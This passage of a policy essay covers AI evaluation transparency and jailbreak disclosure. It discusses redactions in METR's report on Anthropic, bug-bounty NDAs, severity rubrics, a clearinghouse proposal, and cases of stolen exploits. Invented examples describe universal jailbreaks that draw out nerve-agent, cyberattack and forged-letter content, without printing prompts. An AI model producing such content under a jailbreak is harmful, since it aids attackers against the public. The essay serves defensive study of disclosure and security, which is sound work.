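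She can check much less of the explanation. METR judged that by October AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and it reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. The 80% is a subjective estimate that rests partly on hidden evidence, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. These claims matter more to anyone deciding whether to worry about next year, but a reader has to accept or reject them mainly on METR's reputation. Brinsa reports that METR says readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

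An evaluator's right to announce redactions prevents a company from quietly removing evidence until an alarming conclusion looks unsupported. The evaluator's independence still matters, and it matters more as the company redacts more, because announcing a redaction doesn't help readers who distrust the evaluator. Some readers distrust METR because its staff have friends at AI companies.

Inside access let METR make a comparison that no outside test could have produced. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version of the same document, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible the overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied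 a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic could have tried to remove this comparison as non-public information, but let it stand.

### When secrecy is justified

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and the officer responsible for its safety policy, defended the redactions in a post that Brinsa quotes. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

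This is a good argument, because if the danger is that AI research is speeding up, a public account of how one company sped up its research could make the danger worse. But the same information is also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic. A company that cared only about safety would have removed much the same passages as one that cared only about its lead over competitors, so we can't infer Anthropic's motive from the redactions.

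An earlier case shows one way to separate the motives a little. For the 2025 review of its sabotage report, Anthropic showed METR both the full and the redacted versions and asked for public comment on four points:

- the nature and extent of the redactions
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
- whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether they affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report

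METR found the redactions relatively small and on balance justified. It confirmed that the public version marked every redaction, so readers knew that nothing else was missing. It also recommended summarising some redacted information about how models differed in capability, and Anthropic then published more detail on what it had shared.

In 2025 METR judged the cuts Anthropic made to its own document. In 2026 Anthropic made cuts to METR's document, and METR, by Brinsa's account, recorded the company's reason without endorsing it. Someone independent of both could apply the same four questions to the November report, but would need to see the full version and have no stake in defending the company's secrets or METR's conclusions.

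Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had argued six weeks earlier for publishing as much evidence as possible. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that the science of keeping AI under control is too young for anyone to "verify" a company's claims, which are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra argues that investigators should produce evidence that outside scientists can interpret for themselves. She says publication would also expose lazy or overly friendly evaluators, because readers could see how they reached their conclusions. She concedes that no investigation can be fully open. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but left out the prompts and code.

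One of Cotra's reasons conflicts with Anthropic's. She wants companies to read about each other's work in enough detail to copy it, since competitors rarely share such details privately, whereas Anthropic redacted the November report to prevent competitors from copying it. Both can be right if they mean different kinds of detail. A method for detecting model misbehavior is worth sharing with every developer, but a method for training models faster may not be. A company could reasonably agree to publish the first kind by default and redact the second. Such a rule would be hard to apply to the November report because the whole report was about speed.

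Delaying publication is less harmful than permanent secrecy, but it does more harm in AI than in most fields. Brinsa notes that a company can already be using a model internally to help build its successor while the public record ends with the previous generation. Major models are released so close together that a report delayed by three months could come out just as the model it covers is replaced. A fixed limit on delays would help, with publication going ahead unless the company has named a specific harm by that date.

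### Readers between the company and the public

A company could show the full report to a few people who have a duty to judge it, as a middle option between publishing everything and showing it only to the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues propose tiered publication, in which different readers get different amounts of detail. The agreement with Transluce already has two tiers, since the board committee gets everything and the public gets the redacted report. But the committee and the company belong to the same organisation.

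A British parliamentary committee is trying to create a tier of access outside the company. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted November report, but the company declined on 4 December, saying that public disclosure of the redacted material could speed up other developers. Byrne replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He recognises the case for not publishing commercial secrets but says that it "does not preclude" showing them to a committee that must scrutinise the risks. He also says the company's reasoning adds to the concern that AI developers put competition before public safety.

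Byrne's request shows a gap in Anthropic's argument. The danger that rivals will learn how to go faster is a reason to keep the details from rivals, but not from a committee that would keep them confidential. Anthropic could answer that politicians leak, that a committee lacks laboratory-grade security, or that every other parliament would ask for the same. Steps such as a reading room without phones or copies might meet these practical objections. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the report. He wants the US Congress to see the full version and supports a call to subpoena Anthropic.

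Three tiers of access might work for a report like METR's. The public would get the conclusions, the evidence that is safe to publish, and a list of what is missing. A few outside scientists without shares in any developer would read the full text under a confidentiality agreement and publish a short opinion on whether the withheld evidence supports the conclusions. A public authority would also get the full text, since it might have to act on it. The outside scientists would do most to help the sceptical statistician, who would no longer have to rely on METR alone, but this would work only if the company did not choose them.

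### What an employee may tell an evaluator

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing information with an outside group. The allegation alone does not show whether the dismissals were justified. Many employers would dismiss staff who passed on trade secrets without permission, and a company that ignores leaks will find it hard to open its records to anyone. But if the researchers shared safety evidence that outsiders needed to judge OpenAI's claims, the dismissals could lead their colleagues to keep quiet, whatever the company intended.

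Embedded evaluators make such cases more likely, because employees will meet people every day who are there to ask questions but don't work for the company. Suppose a junior engineer at Marta's developer tells her over lunch that someone closed the ticket without trying a paraphrase. He thinks he is helping an official guest, but his manager thinks he has disclosed an internal security record to a contractor. Without a written rule, each can sincerely believe the other is wrong, and the manager decides whether the engineer keeps his job.

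Under terms like Apollo's, Marta would have to involve the company before continuing the conversation, unless the engineer was on the approved list. The company has a fair reason for this, since the engineer may be mistaken or may not realise that what he is describing involves a customer's data. Requiring the company to attest to what employees say, or the evaluator to confirm it some other way, also keeps rumours out of a published report. But the engineer now knows that his employer will hear about it if he talks to Marta, so next time he may say nothing.

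A better rule would let any employee talk to an evaluator in confidence about anything within the agreed scope, without asking permission first. It would list what nobody may hand over, such as customers' data or the files that make up the model. The evaluator would check what she heard against the company's records before publishing it, and would not name her source. Someone outside the employee's chain of command, perhaps the internal auditor Schuett describes, would settle doubtful cases before the conversation.

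The Forum's letter asks for candid talks with staff and for protection from retaliation, but the protection covers only the evaluators. An evaluator who loses her access still has a job, while an engineer who talked to her may lose his. During its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. This was a good question, but the answer would not have included employees who kept their worries to themselves for fear of losing their jobs.

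## Who grades a reported flaw and who may be told

Someone who finds a jailbreak at home lacks the contract, workspace and approved list of people to question that embedded evaluators have, and must first work out whether the company wants to hear about it.

In a second invented case, Ines, a university chemist who tests chatbots at weekends, finds a universal jailbreak. It gets models from three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, to give detailed answers about making nerve agents. Ines wants all three to fix the flaw before anyone else discovers it, and afterwards she would like to say publicly that she found it. She goes to Alder first because it pays for reports like hers.

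### From application to publication

| Step | Who decides | What the decider stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Alder | Fewer worthless reports, and fewer strangers asking its model about weapons |
| Non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract to keep information secret | Alder writes it, and Ines can sign or leave | Time for a repair, and control over what the public hears |
| Submission | Ines | A chance of the bounty |
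| Grading | Alder | A low grade is cheaper and less embarrassing |
| Payment | Alder | Refusal saves money now, though generosity attracts later reports |
| Fix | Alder | A narrow filter is quick, while a broad one may annoy honest customers |
| Publication | Alder, through the NDA | Silence protects its reputation |

Ines loses her bargaining power when she submits the jailbreak. Alder then has it, and the NDA stops her from taking it elsewhere if she disagrees with the grade.

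Alder's terms follow those of OpenAI and Anthropic. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an undated comparison, reports that Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new technique that gets its model to answer a fixed set of harmful questions about biology. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on all five of its biology questions. The offer covered only GPT-5.5 in one desktop product and lasted about three months. Both companies accept only people with relevant experience and make them sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* takes applications on a rolling basis and sends invitations through HackerOne, a website that runs bug bounties for companies.

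OpenAI also has a broader safety bounty, mainly for AI agents that cause material harm. It requires a flaw to work at least half the time and excludes cases where a model merely writes something forbidden. Marta's forged bank letters worked in seven attempts out of ten, which is often enough, but they would have been excluded because the model only wrote them. When the comparison appeared, OpenAI had rewarded six reports since July 2025, and the average recent payout was $250, the minimum. According to the comparison, the most probable explanation is that OpenAI's systems are robust, but OpenAI may also be grading strictly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish what it rejected or why.

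### Three complaints about the present system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that developers grade jailbreaks by unpublished rubrics, that NDAs cover even flaws the developer has fixed, and that it's unclear whether a finder can report a flaw to a second developer whose model shares it. Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks as an independent researcher, and Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. Although Gleave knows people at these companies, the companies still dispute his team's severity grades, set their own timetables for repairs and don't promise to act. Both men would benefit from better channels and more credit for finders, but most of what they complain about appears in the companies' own terms.

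The complaint about rubrics is largely right. The companies announce that a jailbreak must work on a set of questions, but applicants don't know how harmful an answer must be to count. If Alder told Ines that one of her five answers was too vague to help a poisoner, she would have no standard to check that judgment against.

The second complaint is correct. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's ban on disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without express consent. OpenAI's equivalent rule is "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Neither quoted term has an end date. Participants in Anthropic's programme may at least reveal that it exists.

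The two writers claim only that the agreements are ambiguous about shared flaws, but Anthropic's ban, read literally, seems to cover telling a competitor about one. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which applies to its websites and other internet-facing systems, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it separately to each. Anthropic therefore encourages people to tell its rivals about a flaw such as a broken login page, but they may need its permission to share a jailbreak for weapons advice. Adding one sentence to the NDA would make clear whether they need that permission.

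Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes altogether. The undated comparison also lists jailbreaks that produce forbidden content among the things Google won't reward, although Google pays up to $20,000 for other AI flaws, such as an assistant that leaks a user's emails. *FLARE-AI* likewise found that Google directs content violations to separate channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of these, a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints. Neither let them describe a method or guaranteed a response.

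SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to it about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had produced instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. It is bad to miss a report this serious, but one unanswered message doesn't prove that SpaceXAI ignores everyone.

These exclusions would matter less if the models were hard to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from Gleave's own organisation, reports that testers broke the safeguards of SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, while those of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held. The two developers that pay for jailbreak reports did better, but a company that takes safeguards seriously may both pay for reports and build stronger safeguards. Barton-Cooper and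 Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

### Why developers want secrecy

The best reason for an NDA, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, is that Ines could help a murderer if she posted her jailbreak before Alder fixed its model. This justifies keeping the flaw secret until the fix, and probably keeping the exact prompts secret for much longer, since they may still work on Cedar's model. But it doesn't justify forbidding Ines from ever mentioning that Alder once had such a flaw.

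Google thinks disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. If Google is right, a rule that let Ines publish only after a fix could stop her from publishing for years, so she would also need a set date after which she could publish anyway.

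Developers may also fear lawsuits. Legal scholars quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help plaintiffs prove negligence. If Alder answers Ines, its reply is a record that it knew about the flaw. Nobody has shown that a company ignored a report for this reason, but developers are clearly concerned about liability. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then backed away after a public outcry.

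Anthropic follows different rules when it reports flaws in other people's software. Its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, sets a disclosure timeline, which Anthropic may extend if a repair is unusually complex or affects unusually many systems. This is ordinary coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and then tells the public after an agreed delay, called an embargo. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because a software patch can close a hole for good while a jailbreak often returns in new wording, but under this policy the software's maker can't keep the bug secret forever.

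Permanent secrecy also drives away people who find flaws. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, users of the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One wrote that the subject suited them well but that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". People who refuse may post their jailbreaks on social media instead. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

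### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

A disagreement over the severity of one jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw a leading model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, describes what happened. Days after the model's release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it, apparently obtaining information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic called this "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had only verbal evidence. The administration said its source was a "highly credible trusted partner". The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone.

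Anthropic and the officials both had a stake in the dispute, because Anthropic was selling the product and the officials had to justify a drastic order. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* says that the standing of the people involved tends to settle such disputes more than evidence does, because there is no formal process for checking the claims.

After the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic published a draft severity rubric, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Quartz (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the partners working on it, so a company whose researchers reportedly found the disputed jailbreak is helping to write the rules for the next one. A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes:

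- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. Output that speeds up experts scores higher than output that helps only novices.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

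The sum of a jailbreak's scores sets its level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. The grader may then raise the level, for example because no fix is expected soon, but may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. If someone had used a jailbreak to get a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same answer would score zero.

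### What the scale leaves to the grader

The ban on lowering the total would have stopped the head of safety from downgrading Marta's finding. But a company that grades its own model can still choose low scores for the separate axes. It has the most discretion over capability gain, because that score depends on what other tools can do, and the company can often name another tool that does nearly as well.

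A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the maximum score. This makes sense as a measure of present danger. But if a company ever paid reporters by CJS level, someone who kept a technique confidential could earn less than someone who let it get out.

The scale also covers only hacking. Anthropic's cyber safeguards don't cover fraud and scams that don't involve malware, so Marta's letters would presumably get no CJS level, even if they fooled many pensioners.

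CNAS proposes four slightly different axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth means whether the jailbreak lasts for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, and the CNAS scale has none for the skill an attacker needs. Two honest graders using different scales could therefore rank the same two jailbreaks in opposite order, which is a good reason to agree on one scale.

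AI companies may end up owning the shared scale for grading jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, had proposed a rating modelled on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the three companies' plans for a standards body without government oversight. A rubric written by developers is still useful if they publish it, because outsiders can apply it to the same jailbreak and point out a different result, which Ines can't do with Alder's private rubric.

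### Open for hacking, closed for weapons

Along with the scale, Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe its terms. Anyone can submit without an NDA. Finders may publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and may send the same jailbreak to other affected developers. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, whereas for biological and chemical risks it pays well but selects the participants and requires secrecy.

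Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure on Anthropic, which they say badly needed to show, after the government's intervention, that it handled cyber reports properly. That is plausible, but software flaws also differ from nerve agents in that users can protect themselves from a published flaw by installing a patch. This difference justifies keeping Ines's prompts and the model's answers secret for a very long time, but it doesn't justify forbidding her to say, after the repair, that a universal jailbreak existed and how long Alder took to fix it.

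Anthropic has accepted reports of this kind from the public before. The undated comparison mentions a form, announced in May 2025, on which anybody could submit a universal jailbreak and test it against a question about biological weapons. Anthropic promised to contact successful submitters within seven days, but didn't explicitly offer money.

Disclosure terms need a deadline even when they allow researchers to publish. In its bounty for ordinary security bugs, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to tell any third party until they have its written confirmation. If a company can postpone that confirmation indefinitely, it has much the same power as an NDA would give it.

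### What one developer could change

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each developer to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the subject to tell whether a jailbreak is severe. A very detailed rubric for nerve agents might reveal which steps matter most. Alder could publish the general criteria and show the rest only to vetted chemists, including whoever hears appeals.

On appeal, an independent expert would regrade the jailbreak using the same rubric. Alder could overrule the expert only with a senior manager's signature, and it would have to count the case in its published statistics, so a company that regularly overruled its experts would look bad. The expert would be less independent if Alder chose and paid her, for the reasons that applied to Marta's firm, so a pool of experts shared by several developers would be better.

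They would limit what NDAs cover and for how long. Ines would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe her work in general terms once Alder had fixed the flaw or an agreed period had passed. Under the older custom in computer security, this period was a few months. She could tell governments and other affected developers straight away.

Ines also needs legal protection, because asking a model about nerve agents breaks the usage rules of the companies she is trying to help. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Many companies offer one for ordinary security research, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that it may not cover jailbreaks if the company excludes them from its security programme. HackerOne's entry for an older Anthropic disclosure programme, now closed, lists a general safe harbour but leaves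 the separate field for an AI safe harbour empty. The empty field could mean that Anthropic refused to offer one or only that nobody filled it in.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends safe harbours for third-party evaluators. A law would protect Ines better than company promises, since a promise from Alder can't stop Cedar from suing her or closing her account.

### Getting one report to several companies

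*FLARE-AI* presents a free reporting tool and a survey of twelve existing reporting systems. Three accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. One form has seven fields and another has 53, so someone who finds a flaw in several products may have to describe it several times in different ways. The tool's developers consulted 49 people from 32 organisations and asked security researchers to try the tool on flaws they had already found.

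The finder first answers questions about the kind of problem she has found, and her answers determine which further questions appear. The tool then produces a standard, machine-readable report. With one submission, she can have it sent to several developers, to coordinators such as CERT/CC and to public databases of AI incidents. She can also download the report and distribute it herself, in which case the tool stores and sends nothing.

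FLARE-AI saves Ines a lot of typing, but it doesn't settle how severe her jailbreak is or make Cedar reply. It needs the cooperation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are among its partners.

Developers can also warn each other. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains a voluntary agreement from March 2025 under which six members exchange information in confidence: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety purposes, such as improving their safeguards or tests. The Forum says companies hesitate to share because they fear penalties, lawsuits and losing ground to competitors.

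The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers' safety practices, found it unclear how the agreement worked in practice. The Frontier Model Forum has since confirmed in its *Progress Update* that members have exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks, and it credits the sharing with concrete improvements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for figures on how many jailbreaks members shared and how quickly anyone fixed them, but the Forum hasn't published either.

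Ines can't file a report through the arrangement herself, so she depends on Alder to pass hers on. Reports also don't reach companies outside the six, such as SpaceXAI, though the Frontier Model Forum plans to try sharing with other developers. Public authorities don't automatically receive the reports either. The Forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting and argues that companies would share less if sharing triggered a legal duty to report.

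### Ines's jailbreak under the present system

Suppose Alder and Birch belong to the Forum and Cedar doesn't. Ines applies to Alder on 1 March. Alder accepts her three weeks later, and she signs the NDA and sends the jailbreak. In April Alder decides that four of her five answers were harmful and the fifth was too general. It grades the jailbreak moderate and pays her a tenth of the full bounty. She thinks the fifth answer was the most dangerous, but she has nobody to appeal to.

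Ines asks if she may warn Birch and Cedar, and Alder's lawyers promise to look into it. Birch has a similar bounty, but its three-month window closed in February. Alder may send the jailbreak to Birch through the Forum, but Ines won't hear about it if it does. Nobody tells Cedar. If Ines had written to Cedar's general safety address before she signed, she might have got an automated reply.

By June, Alder has a filter that blocks her prompts, but Cedar's model still explains how to make nerve agents. The only outsider who knows this has promised Alder to keep quiet. This can happen without anyone meaning harm. Alder's lawyers are careful but have other work to do, and fixing Cedar's model wouldn't make Alder any safer.

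### The same jailbreak through a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988 CERT/CC has received reports of software flaws, coordinated repairs among all affected companies and organised embargoes. It publishes an advisory once the repair is out, and no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

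On 1 March Ines sends one report to such a body. The staff check who she is, reproduce the jailbreak on every leading model they can access, and ask two outside chemists to judge the answers by a published rubric. The chemists agree with her about the fifth answer, and the staff grade the jailbreak as severe.

In mid-March the clearinghouse tells Alder, Birch, Cedar and the responsible government agency on the same day, under a 90-day embargo. Birch finds a good defence first and shares its training examples through the clearinghouse, which saves the other two several weeks. In June the clearinghouse publishes a notice that lists the affected models, the grade and the number of days each company needed, and names Ines as the finder. The notice leaves out the prompts and the answers. Her bounty comes from a fund that the developers pay into.

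This assumes that all three cooperate, and a clearinghouse without legal powers can't make them. If Cedar has done nothing by June, a notice that names it would warn its customers and embarrass its managers, but would also tell criminals which model to attack. The staff could instead tell only the government and extend the embargo once, but if they always extended it, Cedar's managers would learn that they could wait.

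### Would a clearinghouse be a better grader?

It would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, because the person who grades Ines's jailbreak would no longer work for a company that has to pay for it, fix it and deal with the bad publicity. Grades would also be comparable, since the same people would apply one rubric to all three models.

The clearinghouse would still have other conflicts of interest. If three or four developers provide most of its money, it has a reason not to upset them. It might also rate flaws as more severe than they are, because a body that handles many severe flaws can more easily justify its budget. Publishing the reasons for each grade, as far as safety allows, and having outsiders regrade a random sample would help with both problems.

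CNAS would give much of this work to the US government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would receive jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other models, grade them and authorise publication. Government funding would make the graders independent of the developers. But the NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so it might want some jailbreaks kept secret and unrepaired. After the Fable 5 affair, developers might also worry that any report could lead to a ban. A civilian body could do the grading and consult the NSA only for technical advice.

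The more serious objection is that a clearinghouse would gather working jailbreaks for every major model in one place, where a single thief or dishonest employee could take them all. Today they are spread among companies, contractors and hobbyists, some of whom guard them badly, but no one could steal the whole collection at once. FLARE-AI avoids the problem for reports that the finder downloads and sends herself, but then no independent person grades them. Anyone who reproduces and grades a jailbreak needs a working copy, at least for a while.

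A clearinghouse could reduce the danger by deleting the exploit once the companies have confirmed their repairs, and keeping only the grade, the dates and a general description. But then it couldn't check next year whether Alder's repair still holds. Ines could keep a copy for that check, but her laptop is probably the least secure place to store it.

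## Keeping working exploits from spreading

A clearinghouse would collect working jailbreaks on purpose, but an ordinary red team also collects them as a by-product of testing. Copies of the red team's jailbreaks can spread for months before anyone counts them.

Suppose that on the morning of the sixth day of a red-teaming project, only one tester, Marta, knows how to get the model to produce forged bank letters. By lunch she has shown the three employees on her team, who might build on her method. Her firm saves it in the library of prompts that its testers reuse for other clients. The transcript goes into the developer's bug tracker, which the contractors who maintain it can also read. One of the testers posts a shortened version in a chat group where hobbyists swap jailbreaks, to ask whether it works on other models. A year later the developer publishes a dataset of old attacks to help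 researchers, and nobody checks whether this one still works.

A thief would now need to break into only the least secure of these places, and a buyer would need only one holder willing to sell, though nobody in this story stole or sold anything.

### The arithmetic of access

Suppose each holder of an exploit has a probability *p* of leaking it within a year, and that one person's leak has no bearing on another's. One holder keeps the secret with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* holders all keep it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them leaks it is therefore

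1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Holders | If each has a 1% chance of leaking | If each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% |

Both values of *p* are invented, but the comparison still shows that making every holder ten times as reliable has about the same effect as cutting the number of holders to a tenth. Removing people from an access list is usually easier than making them more reliable. The length of time people keep an exploit affects the risk in the same way as the number of holders, so five holders who keep one for five years have the same 22% chance of a leak as 25 who keep it for one year.

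The assumption of independence leaves out risks that all the readers share. If 200 people read the exploit in one bug tracker, a thief who breaks into the tracker gets it no matter how discreet they are. If the tracker has a 5% chance of a break-in each year, the risk with only five readers rises from 5% to almost 10%. Moving the exploit somewhere safer would reduce the added risk much more than removing readers would.

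People in one office also share habits. If the official system is so slow that everybody copies files to a home laptop, leaks will tend to cluster. For the same average *p*, there will be more years without a leak than the formula predicts, which may persuade managers that the habit is harmless.

Holders also don't all have the same *p*. A group of five in which one member has a 30% chance of leaking is riskier than a group of thirty ordinary holders. The formula also requires *n*, which Marta's developer doesn't know because the access list leaves out the chat group.

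### Stolen tools and an early warning

The security company FireEye (2020) announced that a state-sponsored attacker had stolen the tools its red team used to test clients. The tools ranged from simple scripts to whole attack frameworks, and many were already public. None contained a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. FireEye published hundreds of countermeasures and a list of flaws to patch. When it made the announcement, it had not seen anyone use the stolen tools. In *FireEye Hacked*, Schneier (2020) recalls the much worse theft of NSA hacking tools, which North Korea and Russia later used in attacks that cost more than $10 billion.

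FireEye didn't explain in its announcement how the thief reached the tools, but it evidently had no store that stayed closed to an intruder inside the company. The theft did less harm than it might have because the collection left out the most dangerous kind of exploit. An AI red team could likewise keep unrepaired jailbreaks out of its shared library. FireEye's countermeasures would be harder to copy, because jailbreaks are harder to repair than ordinary bugs.

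Microsoft may have leaked an exploit through a programme meant to protect its customers. The Microsoft Active Protections Program gives security vendors early details of flaws so that they can prepare defences. In July 2025 attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, to break into organisations including US government agencies. According to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* (2025), members of the programme received notifications on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, the day the attacks started.

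Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft investigated whether there had been a leak and then restricted what it sends to members in countries, including China, that require companies to report flaws to their governments. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington policy institute, overstates the evidence by treating the restriction as apparent confirmation that China passed the information to its hackers. The dates fit a leak, but a researcher had demonstrated the flaw at a hacking contest in May, so the programme was not the only possible source.

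Whatever happened in July, Microsoft had been relying on a non-disclosure agreement with companies whose government could legally demand the same information. It had also suspended a Chinese member for breaching the agreement in 2012. Microsoft had not limited each recipient to the information it needed. The affected members now get "a more general written description" when the patch comes out, and no longer receive code that demonstrates the attack, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* (2025). As a result, their customers lose a head start on defence. A clearinghouse that warned AI developers in several countries at once would also have to choose between helping recipients prepare early and keeping working exploits from leaking.

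### The executive who investigated his own theft

Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris, makes exploits for the US government and a few allies. Between 2022 and 2025 Peter Williams, who became its general manager in October 2024, stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. His contracts with the broker promised him more than $4 million. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

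Zetter (2025) reconstructs the case from court papers in *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer*. Trenchant kept its code on a network not connected to the internet, but Williams had legitimate access and carried the files out on a portable drive. In the month he became general manager, the company learned that a foreign broker was selling part of one of its products. It opened an internal inquiry and put Williams in charge of the investigator. The inquiry found no break-in, though it did find that a former employee had once improperly connected an isolated device to the internet.

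Trenchant also dismissed another employee, whom it reportedly suspected of leaking exploits. He denies leaking them. Williams had suspended him in a video call, and Zetter thinks Williams may have been trying to shift the blame. In June 2025, while the FBI was investigating, Williams signed one more contract, for $500,000, and delivered the code a few days before meeting the agents.

Two controls were missing. One person could take an exploit off the secure network without anyone else's approval, and the company let a man with access to the stolen material supervise the investigation into the theft. Investigating a leak should be a separate duty, assigned to someone who could not have caused the leak and doesn't report to anyone who could have.

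Nobody can predict how far such an exploit will spread. Williams recognised some of his own code in use by a South Korean broker, and he still sold the Russians at least one more tool. In a separate case, Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that an iPhone hacking kit called Coruna, possibly of American origin, turned up first with foreign spies and then with criminals. TechCrunch traced the kit to L3Harris, but Pixel Envy's *L3Harris, a U.S. Military Contractor, Likely Built ‘Coruna’ iPhone Hacking Toolkit* notes that it's unclear how it got out, so Williams may have had nothing to do with it.

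### A prize-winning exploit

The Tianfu Cup is a Chinese hacking contest first held in November 2018, shortly after China barred its researchers from contests abroad. Qixun Zhao of the security company Qihoo 360 won the $200,000 top prize for an exploit that took control of fully updated iPhones, according to an MIT Technology Review extract in Slashdot's *How China Turned a Prize-Winning iPhone Hack Against the Uyghurs*. For the next two months, until Apple fixed the flaw, hackers linked to the Chinese government used it to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Techdirt's *Chinese Government's Hacker Competition Is Being Used To Find Exploits* (2021) reports that Apple and the US government confirmed the attacks.

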